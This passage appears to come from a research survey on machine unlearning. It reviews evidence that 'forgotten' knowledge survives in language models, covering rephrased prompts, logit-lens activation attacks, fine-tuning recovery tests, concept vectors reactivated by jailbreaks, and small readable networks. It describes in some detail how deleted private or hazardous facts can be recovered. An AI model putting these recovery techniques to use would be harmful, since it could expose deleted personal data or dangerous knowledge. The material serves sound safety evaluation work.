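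$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the right answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

A retain model meets this definition if nothing in the retain set reveals the answer, but a model that has learned to avoid the right answer does not. If it always answers "1949", anyone who knows how the developers trained it can infer "1948". Gradient ascent can easily produce such a model, because it keeps lowering the probability of the right answer in particular.

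### Evidence that the information survives

Sometimes a different prompt is enough to bring back an unlearned answer. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much each token of a prompt contributes to an answer by deleting the token and recording how far the answer's log probability fell. In one example, a model knew what pay rise nurses in Scotland had accepted, and its answer relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it gave the wrong figure and no longer relied on those words. On BBC news articles, unlearned models relied on much the same words as before in 70% of cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35% of cases where they had forgotten the answer, averaged over six unlearning methods.

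Zhang and colleagues then added a short instruction to focus on the words that the original model had relied on, trying different subsets of them. This recovered an average of 51% of the answers on the news articles and 31% on the Harry Potter books. Trying more subsets gives the model more chances to guess correctly, and choosing the words requires access to the original model. But the unlearned model's weights did not change during these attempts, so many of those answers must still have been available in it.

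Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, looked for deleted answers in the model's activations. They used ROME to make GPT-J reply with a meaningless word instead of a fact. Their attack applied the logit lens at intermediate layers and collected the tokens that ranked highest, or whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next. They counted the attack as a success if the answer was among a small number of candidates, since a phone number has little privacy if an attacker can narrow it down to ten possibilities.

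The attack found the deleted answer 38% of the time with 20 candidates and 18% with one. On another dataset, with the multi-layer editing method MEMIT, it succeeded 89% of the time. Some of these successes may be guesses, since a model that had never learned a fact might also rank the answer among 20 plausible tokens. The result still fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit at one layer overrides a fact that other layers continue to supply.

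Patil and colleagues also tried a defence that makes the predictions at intermediate layers as uninformative as possible. It cut the success rate of the best activation attack from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing the question still recovered the answer 28% of the time, down from 29%. An answer that can no longer be read from the activations for one prompt can therefore still be in the weights.

To test the weights more directly, Deeb and Roger split a set of independent facts into five parts. They unlearned all five in Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened does not reveal when another did, so any recovery on the fifth part should come from information that was still in the model. They measured the recovery rate,

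$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Fine-tuning recovered much of what RMU had suppressed even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on facts the model was meant to retain to 25%.

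The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have recovered about 81% of the gap between chance and the original score, which is still a large recovery.

The results differed for invented birthdays learned through fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same fine-tuning used to test recovery. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the two methods left little that this test could recover. Tests on fine-tuned facts, including those in TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge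 from pretraining.

To separate storage from blocking, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays while training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them did not change. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

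Recovery tests can also be misleading. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations give the model so much new information that they reteach it the material. They conclude that current protocols may both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked. Deeb and Roger's split avoids the most obvious form of this problem by testing the model on facts that are not in the fine-tuning data.

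### Concept vectors before and after unlearning

The restoration experiment by Hong and colleagues suggested that value vectors in late layers survive unlearning. A related study by the same first author, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined individual value vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Each model has 352,256 of them. To find "concept vectors", which are closely tied to one subject, they proceeded as follows:

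1. Multiply each value vector by the unembedding to get a score for every token, and discard the 30% of vectors in each layer that rank lowest by average score.
2. Ask GPT-4 how strongly the 200 highest-scoring tokens of each remaining vector relate to one specialized topic. Keep those with a score above 0.85, and review them by hand.
3. Add random noise to one vector at a time. Keep the vector if the model's answers about its concept change much more than its answers about five other concepts.

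One vector in layer 20 of the LLaMA model gave high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "Ministry" and "wand". The final benchmark, ConceptVectors, contains 105 vectors from LLaMA and 180 from OLMo. All of them come from middle or upper layers, because vectors in early layers tend to represent general or grammatical patterns.

They then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept. The next table gives results for LLaMA. The last two columns use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording of the new answers matches that of the original model's answers.

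| Method | Cosine similarity of the vector to the original | Overlap in top tokens | BLEU, target concept | BLEU, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, toward an empty response | 0.924 | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle, which damages the vector directly | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

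Gradient difference, DPO and NPO changed the answers substantially but moved the concept vectors by less than 1% of their length. Needle destroyed the vector's link to the concept, yet the answers kept about half of their overlap with the originals. Hong, Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining overlap to other parameters that also encode the concept. They consider changing the concept vector necessary but not sufficient for thorough unlearning.

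The noise test is weaker evidence about what a vector stores than it first appears. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 numbers has a length of about 6.4. The distances and cosines that the study reports for Needle imply that LLaMA's concept vectors were originally about 1.3 long, so the noise is about five times as long as the vector it is added to. If a neuron is active mainly on questions about Harry Potter, it will then disrupt answers to those questions whatever its value vector contained before. Setting the vector to zero would be a cleaner test.

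Hong, Yu and colleagues also tracked the coefficients of ten concept vectors in LLaMA. On questions about the concept, the average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. An automated jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, raised the average to 3.51 in the gradient difference model and 2.92 in the DPO model. They conclude that unlearning suppresses the vectors and jailbreaks reactivate them.

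However, the same jailbreak raised the coefficient in the original model to 4.02, so it does more than undo unlearning. Gradient difference lowered the coefficient by only 14%, which seems too little to explain such a large change in the answers, so much of its effect probably comes from other parts of the model.

Damaging these ten vectors directly did protect against jailbreaks. In LLaMA, Needle kept BLEU for the target concept below 0.05 under four handwritten jailbreak prompts, while BLEU for the other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers chose these concepts because their vectors were unusually specific, so the result may not hold for knowledge spread over many vectors.

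### When an intact vector may not amount to knowledge

Producing a fact requires a key that matches the question, a value vector that makes the answer more likely, and later layers that preserve that effect. If unlearning changed the first key in the two-vector example from the first section so that it matched no text, the coefficient of $v_1$ would always be zero, and the model would behave exactly like a model without $v_1$. It is hard to say in what sense the model that still contains $v_1$ knows the fact and the other does not.

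This argument requires that no text activates the key, but most experiments show only that the forget-set questions activate it less. It also leaves out further training, which could repair the key. However, the MUDMAN experiments suggested that a switched-off neuron can be harder to restore than an altered value vector.

It is also uncertain what a concept vector encodes. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea that MLPs store facts to Geva and colleagues' finding that keys respond to shallow patterns in text. Later work made the stronger claim that keys and values store whole facts, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Such a fact has a subject, a relation and an answer. A list of tokens such as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand" shows a topic but no relation, so nobody could learn from it who Harry's best friends are.

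Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding also ignores every layer in between. As with the logit lens in the "historical fiction" example, this can miss content that later layers would use. It can also suggest a clear effect on the output that later layers would cancel. ConceptVectors includes only 0.03% of LLaMA's value vectors, chosen because their tokens form a recognizable topic.

Finally, a retain model may contain similar vectors. A model trained without the Harry Potter books could still learn from reviews and news reports that "Harry", "Row" and "wand" belong together. Requiring unlearning to destroy that association would go beyond removing the books' influence.

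### Traces in a retrained image classifier

An experiment with image classifiers shows that the encoding and retain-model standards can conflict. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget whole classes, then froze everything except the final layer and trained a new final layer on all the classes. If the new layer could recognize the forgotten class, the features below it still distinguished that class from the others. The next table gives accuracy on one forgotten class out of ten:

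| Model | Its own final layer | New final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 67.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten class, but its features still separated that class well because it had learned them from similar images. This model meets the retain-model standard by definition but fails a strict encoding standard. Gradient ascent made the class harder to recognize than retraining did, so it removed something the model had not learned from the forgotten images.

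Gao and colleagues found that many methods reached zero accuracy mainly by turning the final layer's weights for the forgotten class away from its features. Training the final layer alone worked about as well in most settings. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers fixed each class's weights at the average of its features. With one unlearning method, fixing the weights lowered the new layer's accuracy to 31.2%, but the model itself still recognized the forgotten class 12.9% of the time.

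The analogy with language models is limited. A classifier has a separate row of final-layer weights for each class, so unlearning can change the row for "airplane" with little effect on the others. A language model uses the unembedding row for "basketball" for every athlete and every sentence about the sport, so changing that row to remove one player's sport would also damage the model's other uses of the word. The new final layer was also trained on labelled images from the forgotten class, which taught the model the class again. Gao and colleagues leave language models to future work.

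### Networks small enough to read

Researchers can directly inspect how very small networks encode knowledge. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false variables in four groups and is true if every variable in at least one group is true. Each group, called a clause, stands for one concept. After training, the neurons that detect a clause have large positive first-layer weights on its variables, so researchers can identify them from the weights.

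They used three methods to make the networks stop recognizing one clause while still recognizing the others. Gradient ascent and task vectors changed the existing network, while distillation trained a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs and recorded the median time to reach 80% recognition of the clause.

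| Method | Cosine distance from original weights, clause-detecting neurons | Epochs to recover, target clause only | Epochs to recover, all clauses | Epochs to recover, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | Never | Never |

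After gradient ascent, the network passed the output standard, but the clause was still plainly visible in its weights. In nearly half of the runs, the clause returned after fine-tuning on data that contained no examples satisfying it, so the surviving weights must have supplied the missing information. This is good evidence that an encoding the network no longer uses can matter later.

The distance for distillation is less informative because it compares the two networks neuron by neuron, and a new network may assign clauses to different neurons. Training from new random weights on all the clauses could also produce a distance near 1. The lack of recovery is better evidence that the clause was gone.

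Kodama and colleagues also asked whether recovery happened by chance or by reversing the original change. For each neuron, they compared the direction in which unlearning had moved the weights for a clause with the direction in which later fine-tuning moved them. For task vectors, at least 91% of the later movement was parallel to the earlier movement on average, compared with about 42% for two random directions in four dimensions. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning reversed the original change.

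A simpler explanation is that all the variables in a clause have the same role, so any training tends to change their weights together. The measure also treats movement in the same direction and in opposite directions alike. It was almost as high for clauses the network was never meant to forget.

These networks have only two layers and a few concepts, with no attention and no separate stages of recall. They show that gradient ascent can leave a concept's encoding almost unchanged, but not how often this happens in language models.

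### Which standard suits which purpose

An intact encoding matters mainly because someone might be able to use it again. Some traces remain even in the image classifier retrained without the forgotten data, so a model with no traces is a poor general target. The right standard depends on what the unlearning is for and who has access to the model.

The retain-model standard fits privacy requests best, because a person is asking a developer to undo the use of their data. If the developer can afford to retrain, they can compare the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data, is also relevant. Patil and colleagues describe a person who asks a developer to delete their work address and then finds that an attack reliably puts it on a short list. A convincing test would measure how often this happens and compare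 the rate with that of a model that never saw the address.

A model that has lost the facts may still be distinguishable from a retain model. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in both behaviour and internal representations.

Copyright protects wording, so the output standard fits better when the complaint is that a model reproduces a text. The evidence should come from determined attempts to extract long passages, for example by giving the model the start of a page and sampling many continuations. A Harry Potter vector that survives unlearning is weak evidence of reproduction, because a model can store facts about Hermione without being able to recite a chapter. If the rights holder objects to training on the text, blocking the output does not address the complaint, and the retain-model standard applies.

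For hazardous knowledge in models whose weights anyone can download, the recovery standard matters most. An attacker can fine-tune the model, read its activations or edit its weights, so blocking retrieval is not enough if the attacker can easily undo it. The best evidence would come from tests like Deeb and Roger's on knowledge from pretraining, compared against a model that never learned the material. The attack also needs careful tuning. When Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates on a model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning, they recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model.

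Deeb and Roger point out that membership inference is the wrong test here because it tests whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a dangerous fact. Their own test does not cover skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

If a company keeps the weights private and users can only send prompts, blocking retrieval may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. They prefer the stricter standard of removing the information because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and developers tend to overestimate it.
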